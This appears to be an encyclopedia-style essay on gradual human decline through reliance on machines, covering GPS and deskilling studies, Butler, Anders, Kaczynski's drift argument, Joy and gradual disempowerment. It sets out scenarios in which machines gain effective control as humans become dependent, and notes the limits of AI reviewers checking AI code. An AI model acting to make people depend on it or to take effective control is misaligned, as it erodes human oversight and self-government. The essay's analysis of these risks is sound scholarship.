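# Gradual human decline through dependence on machines

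## The idea of decline through dependence, and who writes about it

Gradual human decline through dependence on machines is the idea that people could become inferior to their machines by relying on them a little more at each step, without a war, a revolt or any moment of surrender. Each step may be sensible, because the machine does the task faster or better. But a person who hands over a task practises it less, and after some years cannot do it well alone. If enough people do this with enough tasks, and the machines keep improving, a society may become unable to run itself without them. Writers have described this path since the 1860s, some as a warning and others as a stage towards something better than present humanity.

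Navigation is an everyday example of dependence on machines. A driver with a paper map has to plan a route, watch for landmarks and keep a rough picture of where things are. Satellite navigation usually makes the trip easier, since the driver can follow spoken directions instead, but if the phone battery dies, the driver may not be able to find the way home.

Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 regular drivers from Montreal in virtual mazes with no navigation aid. Those with more lifetime hours of GPS use had worse spatial memory, the kind that builds a mental map from the positions of landmarks. Thirteen of the 50 were retested about three years later, and those who had used GPS most in the meantime showed the steepest decline. Heavy GPS use did not stem from a belief that one's sense of direction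 was poor, which the researchers took as a sign that GPS caused the decline, although 13 people is a small sample to support that conclusion.

The wider literature offers weaker support for the idea. Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), in *GPS Use and Navigation Ability*, reviewed 23 studies and found that GPS use was associated with a poorer mental picture of the surroundings and a poorer sense of direction, though they judged 69% of the studies to be at high risk of bias. Hedrih (2024), in *Use of GPS might reduce environmental knowledge and sense of direction*, a news report on the same review, adds that the associations were very weak, that the review found no significant link with wayfinding, and that cause may run both ways, since people who get lost easily have more reason to use GPS. GPS use may therefore weaken people's mental maps somewhat, but these studies give little reason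 to think that drivers will be unable to find their way if their phones die.

### Terms that are easy to run together

Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head, such as a note, a map or a chatbot, to reduce the mental work of a task. The standard definition in psychology, which Florean, Stragà and colleagues (2026) quote in *Get the unbalance right*, is broad enough to include counting on one's fingers. A phone reminder is a typical and useful example. According to *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, offloading can cut memory errors in experiments by a factor of ten or more. Someone who sets a reminder has not yet lost anything, and the later effects depend on which part of the work they offload. *Layer-sensitive cognitive offloading in generative AI-assisted writing* contrasts a student who asks a chatbot to tidy the language of an essay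 with one who takes the claims and counterarguments from it. The second student misses practice in developing arguments, which they will need to do when writing an essay unaided.

Deskilling happens when people lose a skill, or newcomers fail to learn it, because a machine does the work. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites a case in which endoscopists worked for 12 weeks with an AI system that helps to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn cancerous. When they then worked without it, their detection rate was 21% lower in relative terms, so they had become worse at the job but could still do it.

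A person or society depends on a machine when they can no longer do something they need without it. A company might run its logistics through an AI system and keep no other way of doing it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that such a company may have every legal right to switch the system off, and physical access to it, and still be unable to do without it. People can also feel dependent while they are still able to manage without the machine. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of how young adults see AI dependence, one participant reports feeling "almost helpless" without a chatbot while knowing that learning without one is possible. That person still has the ability but has lost confidence, which may lead to dependence in time.

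Enfeeblement is a broad decline in a whole population's abilities caused by reliance on machines. The endoscopists' loss was narrower, since they lost part of one skill and presumably kept their other abilities. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) proposes monitoring enfeeblement with agreed measures of attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory and physical health. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) uses the stock illustration, the film *WALL-E*, whose humans are too weak to walk and depend entirely on the machines that look after them.

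Disempowerment is the loss of human influence over what happens, whether or not human abilities have declined. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a state funded by taxes on AI profits instead of on its citizens' labour, which therefore has little incentive to represent them. Those citizens might still be healthy, well educated and comfortably off. Conversely, people may lose a skill such as map-reading and still govern themselves well.

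### Who writes about it

Two groups of writers recur in this literature. They describe much the same process but disagree about whether it is a loss and what people should do about it.

Transhumanists believe that humans should use technology to go beyond their present biological limits. They usually aim for much longer life, greater intelligence and greater wellbeing. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in the 1950s, but Thomas (2024), in the critical history *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, finds most of the programme already in Victorian writers and traces its roots to the Enlightenment. Transhumanists disagree about machines. Some expect artificial intelligence to outstrip unaided people soon and think people can keep up only by merging their minds with computers. Others expect it to remain a tool and hope to increase human intelligence through genetic engineering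 and drugs.

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist whose forecasts have shaped the movement as much as anyone's, rejects the label "transhumanist", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the sociologist James Hughes have become ambivalent about it. Thomas sensibly counts as transhumanist anyone who advocates radical technological enhancement, whatever they call themselves.

"Critical humanist" is a working label for a writer who judges technology by whether people keep and exercise their own abilities and judgment. It does not refer to an organised movement. Others have grouped roughly the same authors under other names. Western Sydney University's *Where have all the Luddites gone?* uses "the techno-critical tradition" for figures such as the historian Lewis Mumford and the media critic Neil Postman. The Frailest Thing's *Humanist Technology Criticism* uses the phrase in its title, and traces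 the habit of defining the human against the mechanical to the early nineteenth century. Hardeck (2018) groups Mumford and Postman with Martin Heidegger, Günther Anders and Erich Fromm, as people who protested against a technocracy that left the individual no room. The label "critical humanist" is a convenience, since Heidegger also wrote a famous letter against humanism.

These critics largely share the claim, summarised in *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, that technology is not neutral and that how people do things determines who they are. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul took this furthest. He held, according to The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society*, that the whole complex of efficient methods had outgrown human control even where people could still govern a single device.

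Transhumanists and critical humanists can both claim the Enlightenment. Transhumanists cite its faith in reason as their inheritance. Kant defined immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without guidance from another, and blamed it on a lack of resolve. A critical humanist could read that definition as a fair description of someone who asks a chatbot before thinking.

Much of the recent writing comes from AI safety researchers, who belong to neither camp and took up the subject because they worry about control and survival. They took the term "enfeeblement" from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and critical humanists have since also adopted it. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, argues that Russell's concern with lost knowledge misses the worse danger that people lose the capacity to care about anything.

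The idea goes back to Samuel Butler's 1863 letter "Darwin among the Machines". E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" appeared in 1909, Ellul's *The Technological Society* in French in 1954, and the first volume of Anders's *The Obsolescence of Man* in German in 1956. The transhumanists Hans Moravec and Kurzweil published *Mind Children* in 1988 and *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999. Postman's *Technopoly* appeared in 1992 and Theodore Kaczynski's manifesto in 1995. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes at length the manifesto's passage on how humanity might "drift" into dependence. Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" appeared in 2000, Russell's *Human Compatible* in 2019, *Gradual Disempowerment* in 2025, and Rousse's paper in 2026.

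### The argument in five premises

Few of these works set the argument out in full. Put together from its parts, it runs:

1. At each step, handing a task to the machine benefits whoever does it.
2. Abilities that go unused weaken or are not passed on.
3. Past some point the handover cannot be undone.
4. Machines keep improving, so the gap widens.
5. The result is a loss even if people are comfortable.

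Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, come close to stating the first three in a row. In their account, people make countless small decisions to delegate, each rational in isolation; their skills and confidence shrink, which makes the next delegation more attractive; and eventually society has dismantled so much of what it needs to function unaided that going back is practically impossible. They present little measurement to support this mechanism. For instance, they say that GPS has diminished spatial reasoning with considerably more confidence than the navigation research supports.

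Premise 1 explains why people would come to depend on machines without being forced or tricked into it. Without the premise, they would stop once relying on machines made them worse off. The premise requires only that each choice benefit whoever makes it, at the time they make it. The argument therefore still holds even if a firm gains by automating a department while its staff lose.

If unused abilities stayed intact, contrary to premise 2, reliance would be a convenience that anyone could drop at will. The premise covers both losing abilities and never developing them, and the second could happen without the first. Drivers might keep their sense of direction for life but raise children who never develop one. *Does GPS Use Impair Navigation Skills?* (He, Protzko and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 1,065 adults of all ages, with results consistent with that worry. However, the survey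 relied on self-reports, and comparing young adults with old ones does not easily separate the effect of generation from the effect of age. The disempowerment version of the argument does not need premise 2. Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires only that machines be more competitive than people, so proof that human skills were holding up would not refute it.

Premise 3 distinguishes a lasting decline from a temporary dip. Without it, a long outage or a change in schooling would be enough to bring the lost abilities back. Lock-in is the point after which giving up the machine is harder than people can or will bear. *The enrichment paradox* tries to derive such a point from a mathematical model inspired by bacteria that live inside a host and shed the genes the host makes redundant. One of them, *Buchnera aphidicola*, has gone from about 4,300 genes to 580. In the model, human capability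 holds steady until the machine's capability passes a threshold of roughly 0.85, and then it collapses. Recovery from near zero takes longer than any institution plans for, but reserving 20% of tasks for unaided work preserves most of the capability. The abruptness of the collapse is hard to reconcile with the idea of gradual decline. A sceptic could also object that the model only works out the consequences of its assumptions and doesn't show that human skill behaves anything like a bacterial genome.

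Dependence on a machine that does not improve is familiar and may be harmless. Most people who cannot tell the time from the sun are content to rely on clocks. Under Premise 4, machines keep improving, so there are new tasks to hand over every few years. People also fall behind an improving machine even if they lose no ability. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that these scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. A long plateau would leave existing dependence in place but give people time to adapt to it.

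Premise 5 is a value judgment, so evidence such as maze results or detection rates cannot settle it. Someone who rejects it can accept the other four and conclude that dependence on machines will give people a comfortable life. Rousse defends the premise by listing what he thinks people would lose: the readiness to let something matter, the skill of putting a concern into words, the courage to commit themselves without guarantees, and the habit of making and keeping promises with others. He grants that machines that supply whatever people want would bring ease and leisure, but denies that they would bring meaning. He also calls care morally neutral, since drug cartels care about their work too. His case therefore rests on the claim that a life in which things matter is better than one in which they do not, whatever those things are.

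## What it means for humans to become inferior to machines

People who say that humans will become inferior to their machines may mean any of four things. Relative inferiority means that humans are worse than machines because machines have improved. Absolute decline means that humans, once the machine is gone, are worse at a task than earlier humans were. A subordinate position means that humans have to fit in with someone else's needs whatever their own abilities, as a servant or a domestic animal does. Felt inferiority is a person's sense of being worth less than a machine. Each can occur without the others, so evidence for one does not establish the rest.

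### Four senses that come apart

Garry Kasparov was world chess champion when he lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. His own play had not declined, and two years later he reached the highest rating of his career. The win gave Deep Blue no authority over him or anyone else. Players today train with programs they cannot beat, and many improve by doing so. People can therefore be inferior to machines at a skill while getting better at it themselves.

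Machines now outperform people at far more than chess. In late 2026, the best AI systems solve mathematics problems that almost no one can solve, and write software much faster than programmers. They are less dependable in open-ended research, where people still choose the questions and have to judge the results.

People can decline in absolute terms without any machine surpassing them. The endoscopists who did worse once their AI aid was gone had declined compared with their own past performance, but the aid had not become better than them at their job. It only marks suspicious spots on a screen and cannot examine a bowel by itself.

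People can be subordinate to a machine without being less capable than it. Scheduling software may set where a warehouse worker goes all day, and how fast, although the software cannot lift a box and the worker has lost no skill. Strictly speaking, the worker obeys the firm that installed the software, and in many examples of people serving machines, they are likewise obeying other people.

Feeling inferior to a machine doesn't always match being worse than it at a task. A translator may feel ashamed of her work because a program translates a page in seconds, even if her own version is more accurate, while hardly anyone feels ashamed that a calculator is better at long division.

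Relative inferiority rests on the fourth of the five premises, that machines keep improving, and absolute decline on the second, that unused abilities weaken.

### Butler's letter of 1863

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a June 1863 letter to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press*, Butler asked what would follow if Darwin's theory applied to machinery. He signed the letter "Cellarius".

Butler begins by treating machines as living kinds with a line of descent. The lever developed into the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day, much faster than animals or plants change. He sees a "mechanical kingdom" now appearing, just as animal life followed vegetable life. Usefulness to humans shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals. He even finds vestigial organs, explaining in a footnote that the small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe is the remnant of a broad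 base that once kept the hot bowl off the table.

He then asks who will succeed humans as the dominant creature on earth. He argues that people keep giving machines more power and more capacity to regulate themselves, and that this capacity will in time do for machines what intellect has done for humans. "In the course of ages we shall find ourselves the inferior race," he writes. He expects humans to be inferior in both power and self-control, since machines feel no jealousy, avarice or ambition. The claim about power is a clear case of relative inferiority. The moral claim is much weaker, because self-control is a virtue only in creatures that have impulses to control, and a steam engine has none.

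Butler predicts that humans will then be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He thinks humans will probably be better off than in their present wild state, and expects them to go on existing and "even to improve". He therefore predicts that humans will become subordinate and inferior to machines without declining in absolute terms, and his letter describes no loss of human skills.

Butler expects machines to treat people kindly because each needs the other. Machines cannot eat people, but they need people to fuel them, repair them and build their successors. He argues that if humanity vanished, machines would fare at least as badly as the people of Britain would if all their animals died and foreign trade stopped. This dependence protects people only while machines cannot reproduce. Butler observes that machines already help to make machines, and that people would love to see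 "a fertile union between two steam engines". The reason for kindness would then disappear, though Butler does not draw this conclusion. The number of horses fell steeply in rich countries once engines could do their work, which is a discouraging precedent. The comparison of humans to kept animals has lasted, and Moravec later wrote of humans as pets.

Butler ends the letter by calling for war against machines. He argues that more men spend their lives tending machines every day, so anyone who wishes the species well should destroy every machine and return to the primeval condition. If readers reply that this is impossible, he says, that proves their servitude has already begun. But the same reasoning would make people slaves to wheat, since they cannot give up farming either, and few would call themselves that. People who depend on something are not subordinate to it unless they have to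 put its needs before their own. The men who shovelled coal into a ship's furnace were closer to that position, though they took their orders from the ship's officers, not the engine.

### How far the letter is satire

Much of the letter is a joke. Butler apologises for knowing too little to sort machines into genera and species, regrets that courtship between steam engines is still far off, and offers the whole field of study "gratis" to the local Philosophical Society. His choice to publish in a newspaper, which needed a printing press, may also suggest that he did not seriously want to destroy every machine.

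It is harder to say what he was making fun of. He probably wasn't mocking Darwin, even though Darwin's theory looks silly when applied to tobacco pipes. The editor R. A. Streatfeild, in his notes to Butler's posthumous collection *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), describes him in these years as an ardent supporter of Darwin. Six months before the letter, Butler had published a dialogue in *The Press* defending the *Origin of Species*. Darwin recommended it to a magazine editor as a clear and accurate account of his theory.

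Butler seems to have followed a theory he believed to see what it implied. His call to destroy all machines is best read as a joke. His remark that more and more people were spending their working lives tending machines was a fair observation about 1863, and he returned to it later.

### Machines as added limbs

Two years later, back in England, Butler sent *The Press* an essay with the opposite thesis, titled "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "drunken night thoughts"). After warning that some readers may find only a drunken dream in it, he calls the earlier correspondent's view of machines as rivals with a life of their own "a mistake". He argues that machines are limbs humans have added to their bodies, and that the human organism now develops mainly by acquiring them.

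The argument starts with an ape that picked up a stick. Carrying sticks helped its descendants to walk upright, and they then used the sticks as weapons and levers. Their minds grew as their hands had more to handle. Other animals gain new organs only through slow changes in their bodies, but humans can add organs by forethought, in the form of tools. On this view, an umbrella is an organ for wet weather, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. A man's memory "goes in a pocket-book", an idea that philosophers later revived as the extended mind.

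Butler ranks whole peoples by their tools, in the racial language of his time, but he finds the greatest physical difference between the rich and the poor. He treats the means of travel as legs, and a poor man lacks the ones that let a rich man go from New Zealand to England whenever he likes.

If machines are limbs, it is hard to see how anyone could be inferior to them in the relative sense, just as nobody is inferior to their own legs for being unable to run without them. It makes more sense to compare one equipped person with another, and Butler sees plenty of inequality between such people. He adds that a man who commands a thousand horse-power is more highly organised than a man who commands one, though this does not make him a better man.

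Absolute decline is harder to explain away. A defender of the limb view could say that testing people without their machines is like testing a runner after an amputation. This reply works well for spectacles, which rarely fail and belong to the wearer. It works less well for a train or a chatbot, because the company that owns it can withdraw it, and what the user can do alone then matters a great deal.

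The limb view also fits badly with machines that act without direction. A hand that moved by itself would alarm its owner, and in 1863 Butler had identified self-regulation as the feature that would make machines humanity's successors. Even a real part of the body can dominate a person's life, as a back with chronic pain can. Humans could therefore be subordinate to machines even if machines are limbs.

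Butler put both theories into his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose narrator discovers a country that has banned advanced machinery. Three chapters, beginning with "The Book of the Machines", give extracts from the treatise that led to the ban. Its author argues, as Butler did in his 1863 letter, that machines are evolving and will supplant humans, but he puts more emphasis on how gradual the change will be, with the servant becoming the master by steps too small to notice. Another Erewhonian writer replies that machines are only extra limbs, but he loses the argument, and the Erewhonians destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years. In the preface to the second edition, Butler denied that he had meant to ridicule Darwin.

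### Anders on falling behind one's own products

Günther Anders describes how people can be inferior to themselves. He was a German-Jewish philosopher who studied under Husserl and Heidegger, fled the Nazis in 1933, and spent 14 years in the United States. The publisher's announcement in Progressive Geographies' *Günther Anders, The Obsolescence of the Human* (2025) dates the first full English translation of his main work, by Christopher John Müller, to December 2025.

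Anders (1956), in *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen*, uses "Promethean gap" for the distance, growing every day, between people and the things they produce. The name comes from Prometheus, the Titan of Greek myth who stole fire for humans. Anders also finds this gap between human faculties. People can make a hydrogen bomb but cannot picture what it would do, and they can bomb hundreds of thousands of others but cannot mourn them. Conscience lags behind knowledge, and the body, which has hardly changed since people lived in caves, lags furthest behind. Toscano's *The Promethean Gap* summarizes this as a conflict between the capacity to produce and the capacity to perceive.

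One of Anders's examples is an American bomber pilot who tried after the war to grasp what he had done, failed, and retreated to a monastery. The pilot's imagination had declined only relative to the task it faced. It was presumably no weaker than his grandfather's, but his grandfather never had to picture what bombs had done to a city. Anders says imagination may be unable to catch up, because products may be changing too fast for any creature with human limits, and people may already have built a world they cannot keep pace with.

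"Promethean shame" is the shame people feel when they compare themselves with the things they have made and find themselves inferior. Anders dates the idea to March 1942, when he visited a technical exhibition in California with a companion he calls T. Whenever one of the complicated machines started up, T. lowered his eyes and fell silent, and he kept his hands behind his back. Anders concluded that T. was ashamed of his hands because they were clumsy, old instruments next to the precise machines.

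Anders thought T. was fundamentally ashamed that he had been born rather than made. A machine exists because of calculation, while a person comes from the blind process of conception and birth. The self-made man of the nineteenth century was proud and wanted to owe his existence only to himself, whereas his successor wants to be a product because he thinks products are a higher class of being.

Anders rejects the objection that people ought to be proud of machines because "we" built them. He argues that some 99 per cent of people had no part in making a computer, and that factory workers handle too small a piece of a product to recognise themselves in the result. Most people encounter products in shops, as things they can or cannot afford. Someone seeing a computer at work for the first time therefore marvels at what *it* can do, half frightened and half ashamed. In a passage reposted in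 Desperado Philosophy's *Promethean Shame* (2026), the technology writer Nicholas Carr calls this one of the more perceptive descriptions of how people confront generative AI.

There is little evidence that such shame is common. Anders concedes that people seldom observe it directly, and explains that those who are ashamed hide it, often behind a show of indifference. That is true of shame in general, but it lets him count both embarrassment and indifference in favour of his theory. T. never said what he felt, and he may have been bored rather than ashamed.

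Pollman, in *On the Asynchronicity of Günther Anders*, points to a firmer basis in the jobs Anders did in exile. A worker who fails to keep up with a machine suddenly sees himself as an inept leftover. Anders openly defends exaggeration as a method, comparing it to a microscope that enlarges what the naked eye would miss, but enlarging something does not show how common it is.

Some people have wished to be more like machines. Toscano cites the Italian futurist Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, who in 1911 looked forward to the union of man and motor and imagined aviators growing a prow from the breastbone. Marinetti wrote with bravado, but Toscano detects a fear of industrial mass society underneath. Fuchs, in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*, finds Promethean shame in Kurzweil's hopes of re-engineering the body's organs and moving the mind onto computers. That diagnosis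 is too quick, because people wanted to escape old age and death long before computers existed, and someone can want a better heart without being ashamed of the one they have.

### Whether the comparison is the mistake

Anders calls it indisputable that machines surpass people in strength, speed and precision, and that human thinking compares badly with a computer's, but he objects to what people infer from this. An American air force instructor had told his cadets that humans, measured against their tasks, were a "faulty construction". Anders answers that a human can count as a construction at all, let alone a faulty one, only by the standards of devices. By adopting those standards, the instructor has, in Anders's phrase, deserted to the devices' camp.

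The instructor's way of thinking had practical results, which Anders discusses under their English name, "human engineering". Researchers put people into pressure chambers and centrifuges to find the most their bodies could bear, trained them to bear it, and then raised the limit, so that the body would suit the machine.

Anders is right to reject the instructor's claim that the human being is a faulty construction, because no single scale ranks a whole person below a whole aircraft. Pilots black out in steep turns because nobody designed the human body for flight. By the instructor's reasoning, an aircraft would also be a faulty construction, because it cannot heal its own scratches.

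For many tasks, however, the standard was human from the start. Patients wanted doctors to find tumours long before machines could help, so a patient who minds a missed tumour has not adopted a machine's point of view. The objection also doesn't apply to absolute decline, which compares people with earlier people. A reader can therefore agree with everything Anders writes about the instructor and still worry about the endoscopists.

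It is also unclear what standard Anders would prefer. He cannot easily appeal to human nature. *Unworldliness* (Bolin, 2024) explains that in his early philosophy humans have no fixed essence and are artificial by nature, because they find no ready-made place in the world and so build one. A critic could ask why they should not rebuild their bodies too. Anders gives a partial answer in his 1956 book, where he writes that humans are much freer to design the stage on which they live than to change themselves as actors on it. If so, it makes more sense to judge products by people, asking whether anyone can imagine, feel and answer for what a product does. *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence* (Dawsey, 2026) finds Anders moving towards such a "product critique", which means accepting or rejecting particular products.

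Writing as a socialist, Dawsey objects that Anders blames mechanisation and leaves out capitalism. The correction is useful even to readers who do not share his politics, because people set the standards by which humans are judged against machines. An air force wanted pilots who could fly higher, and an employer decides whether to judge a clerk by speed. Such decisions affect how far people come to rely on machines. If an employer judges a job only by speed and precision, a machine will eventually do it better, and the people who hand such jobs to machines will have a good reason each time.

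## How voluntary reliance grows without anyone deciding on it

People can have a good reason each time they hand a task to a machine and still end up in a situation they would not have chosen. The best-known statement of this idea is a passage in the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, whose home-made bombs killed three people over 17 years. *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* published the manifesto under duress in 1995. Kurzweil quoted the passage in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, made it famous among readers of *Wired*.

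### Kaczynski's argument

Kaczynski asks readers to suppose that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people can. People then either let the machines make all their own decisions or keep control of them. Nobody, a reader may object, would be foolish enough to hand over all power. Kaczynski agrees that people would not do so deliberately, and he does not expect machines to seize power either. He thinks humanity might "drift into a position of such dependence" that it has no practical choice except to accept whatever the machines decide. His steps are:

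1. Society and its problems become more complex, while machines become more intelligent.
2. People let machines make more of their decisions, because those decisions bring better results.
3. The decisions that keep the system running become too complex for people to make intelligently.
4. The machines are then in effective control, and people cannot turn them off, since that would amount to suicide.

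This argument, like Kulveit and colleagues', does not assume that anyone loses a skill. People could reach step 3 with their abilities intact because the problems had become too hard for them.

The argument is weakest between steps 3 and 4. An airline passenger cannot fly the plane but still chooses where to go. Similarly, people might be unable to run an electricity grid without machines and still decide who gets the electricity and what it costs. The machines would be in control only if they also set the aims, or if people could no longer tell whether they were getting what they had asked for. The second possibility is plausible in a very complex system, but Kaczynski does not argue for it.

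He is equally gloomy about the case in which people keep control. A tiny elite would then run the large systems, and everyone else's work would be unnecessary. The elite might kill the rest of humanity if it were ruthless. If it were kind, it would feed people, give them hobbies and "treat" anyone who was dissatisfied, but the population would still be reduced to "the status of domestic animals". This resembles Butler's comparison with horses and dogs, but with human keepers instead of machines.

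### Joy's reason for listening, and two replies

Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read the passage in a preprint that Kurzweil gave him in 1998. The book doesn't reveal that Kaczynski wrote it until the reader turns the page. Kaczynski had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt that he could easily have been the next target. He still saw some merit in the reasoning and felt obliged to confront it, writing that calling Kaczynski a Luddite "does not dismiss his argument". Passages by Moravec also seemed to him to support it.

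Joy was right to separate the argument from its author, because readers can judge for themselves, without trusting Kaczynski, whether people hand over decisions when the results improve. Kaczynski's character would have mattered more if he had been reporting an experiment. Joy also finds merit in only a single passage, and even a sound argument about dependence would not justify killing anyone.

Joy took his worries to Danny Hillis, co-founder of the supercomputer company Thinking Machines. Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. He was answering Kurzweil's forecast that humans would merge with robots, not Kaczynski's passage. Hillis had already said he would accept a silicon body if it let him live to 200, which would be a deliberate choice rather than a gradual drift.

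Hillis's reply concedes most of Kaczynski's argument, since Kaczynski also expects changes too gradual to provoke refusal. The remaining dispute is whether getting used to a change makes it acceptable. People got used to lifts and anaesthetics, and were right to, but they also get used to long commutes and bad air. Adapting to a change shows that people can bear it, but it is weak evidence that the change was good, because the people judging it have changed too.

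Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, raise a different objection to Joy, arguing that forecasters project a technology's path into the future and forget that society can alter it. In 1974, nuclear experts predicted that the United States would have some 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but it had about 100. Genetically modified crops looked unstoppable in the late 1990s, until protests, boycotts and regulation changed their prospects within a few years.

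Brown and Duguid were mainly answering Joy's fear of machines and organisms that copy themselves. Their examples fit drift less well, because protesters could point to a reactor or a field of maize but have no obvious target in drift. Brown and Duguid themselves observe that computers seemed to arrive quickly but in fact arrived rather slowly, and to generally good press. They also joked in 2001 that computers able to handle natural language were forever just around the next corner, but chatbots can now do this. Their general point that people who notice drift can do something about it still stands.

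### In what sense drift is voluntary

The drift into dependence on machines is voluntary only in a limited sense. People choose the individual steps without choosing where they lead, much as drivers choose to drive without choosing the traffic jam that results. People are also not always fully free to refuse a given step.

People can choose each use of a machine without ever choosing to depend on it. Few consent to dependence the way a patient consents to an operation, after being told the risks. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a letter knows what they will get today, but nobody tells them what a thousand such requests may do to their own writing, partly because nobody is sure. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes overreliance, such as accepting a wrong answer, as typically unintentional. It distinguishes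 these lapses from overdependence, a lasting pattern in which a system replaces a person's own judgment and learning.

Some people know the risks and delegate anyway. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, point out that adults sometimes choose to defer to others and that this need not harm them. They see more potential for harm when people defer without informed consent or adequate safeguards.

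Habit makes the choice less deliberate. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic told its researchers that they first gave its model Claude simple tasks and gradually moved on to more complex ones. The Decoder reports a similar pattern among users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. New users let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give it more freedom. Some of this is reasonable learning, because users have good reason to trust a tool that has worked hundreds of times more than a new one. It becomes mere habit when users would no longer notice if the tool got worse, and this is hard to detect from records of who approved what.

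Competition makes it hard to avoid relying on machines. A translator who would rather work alone may lose her clients to colleagues who use software and charge half as much. Nobody forces her to use it, but her colleagues' choices have made working without it a worse option. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against AI alone. If these teams win because they are faster, they may win even when their work reflects human values less well.

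Companies face the same pressure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) argues that effectively slowing AI development would probably be good, but that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. The company expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It is legally free to stop now, but believes that stopping alone would achieve much less. Joy similarly attributed the race to develop new technologies to "our habits, our desires, our economic system, and our competitive need to know".

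Children do not make these choices. If parents stop using a skill and schools stop teaching it, the next generation depends on the machine without ever having given anything up. This can be fair to them, since every generation decides what to teach and few adults resent never having learned to shoe a horse. The children have a stronger complaint if nobody is left to teach them the skill when they want it, or if they need it to judge whether the machine serves them well. Hillis's prediction is most likely to hold for these children, because they have always depended on the machine and have no change to get used to.

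### Why delegating makes sense for one person

An example with invented numbers shows how strong the case for delegating can be. Suppose an accountant's work scores 80 when she works alone and 85 with a machine. Her score with the machine rises one point a year as the machine improves, while her score without it falls two points a year because she no longer practices. After ten years she scores 95 with the machine and 60 without it, while a colleague who has never used it still scores 80.

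Whether she or her colleague does better depends on how often the machine is unavailable. If it is absent for a share *p* of her working time, her average score in the tenth year is

95(1 − *p*) + 60*p* = 95 − 35*p*.

This is higher than 80 as long as *p* is below 15/35, or about 43%, so her colleague would come out ahead only if the machine were missing for more than two working days in five. If it were missing 1% of the time, she would average 94.65. The break-even point falls as her skill declines, from 75% after one year to 50% after five, but few people would keep using a tool that failed half the time.

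She could also protect her skill by practising. Suppose that working alone one day in five is enough to keep her unaided score at 80. (The bacterial model in *The enrichment paradox* has a similar result.) Her average while the machine is available drops from 95 to 92, because she scores 80 on practice days, but she scores 80 instead of 60 when the machine fails. Practising therefore raises her overall average only if the machine is absent more than about 13% of the time (3/23). If the machine is more reliable than that, even this much practice lowers her average.

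Each year she also has more reason to keep delegating, though she never decided to lose the skill. At the start, she gives up five points if she works without the machine. Ten years later she gives up 35, because she can no longer go back to 80 at will.

The example assumes that a bad day hurts her about as much as a good day helps her. That is roughly true of much office work. It would be false for a pilot, who has good reason to practise because one very bad day can outweigh years of slightly better ones.

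### When everyone does the same

If every accountant gains by delegating and nothing else changes, accountants as a group gain too. Anyone who thinks the group will be worse off needs to explain how choices that are good for each person can do harm together.

One possible premise is that machines fail for everyone at once. Suppose a bank employs a thousand such accountants, each of whose machines is unavailable 1% of the time. If the machines fail independently, about ten people score 60 on a typical day, and the other 990 can cover for them. If everyone uses the same service and it is down on 1% of days, the long-run average is still 94.65, but the whole staff scores 60 on three or four days a year. A bank that needed an average of at least 70 to keep accurate books would have to close on those days.

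No accountant can prevent this alone. If one of them had kept her unaided score at 80, the average during an outage would rise from 60 to 60.02. She would do all the work of practising, and the bank would get most of the small benefit. The bank has a reason to pay for practice, because it loses money when it closes. Where an outage would also harm people outside the bank, a government might have to require practice.

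The assumption of a shared failure is realistic in some fields. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that organisations in healthcare, infrastructure and public safety may buy the same AI systems, so that one weakness affects them all. They also say that markets could crash suddenly if many financial systems misread the same piece of news and react in the same way.

Another possible premise is that machines make errors only skilled people can catch. Suppose the accountant can spot a certain kind of error only while her unaided score is at least 75. She falls below that after three years. Her recorded score may stay high, because unnoticed errors don't lower it. A few skilled checkers could protect everyone, but then each accountant can leave the checking to somebody else, and eventually there may be no checkers left.

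Joy uses antibiotic overuse in his essay to illustrate unintended consequences in general, but it is also a real case of private benefit and public harm. An antibiotic may help the patient who takes it, but overuse breeds resistant bacteria that can infect people who never took the drug.

It is unclear how many errors will need human experts to catch them. Anthropic's engineers missed the bugs behind past incidents on its website, and the company found that an automated review by Claude would have caught roughly a third of them and missed the rest. If machines become good enough at checking machines, the loss of human checkers will matter less. But a reviewer built on the same model that wrote the code may miss the same errors.

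### How much people delegate

The most dramatic figures come from software. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic is describing its own product here. It counts lines it can attribute to Claude and calls the estimate conservative because its tracking has gaps. Some of its leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

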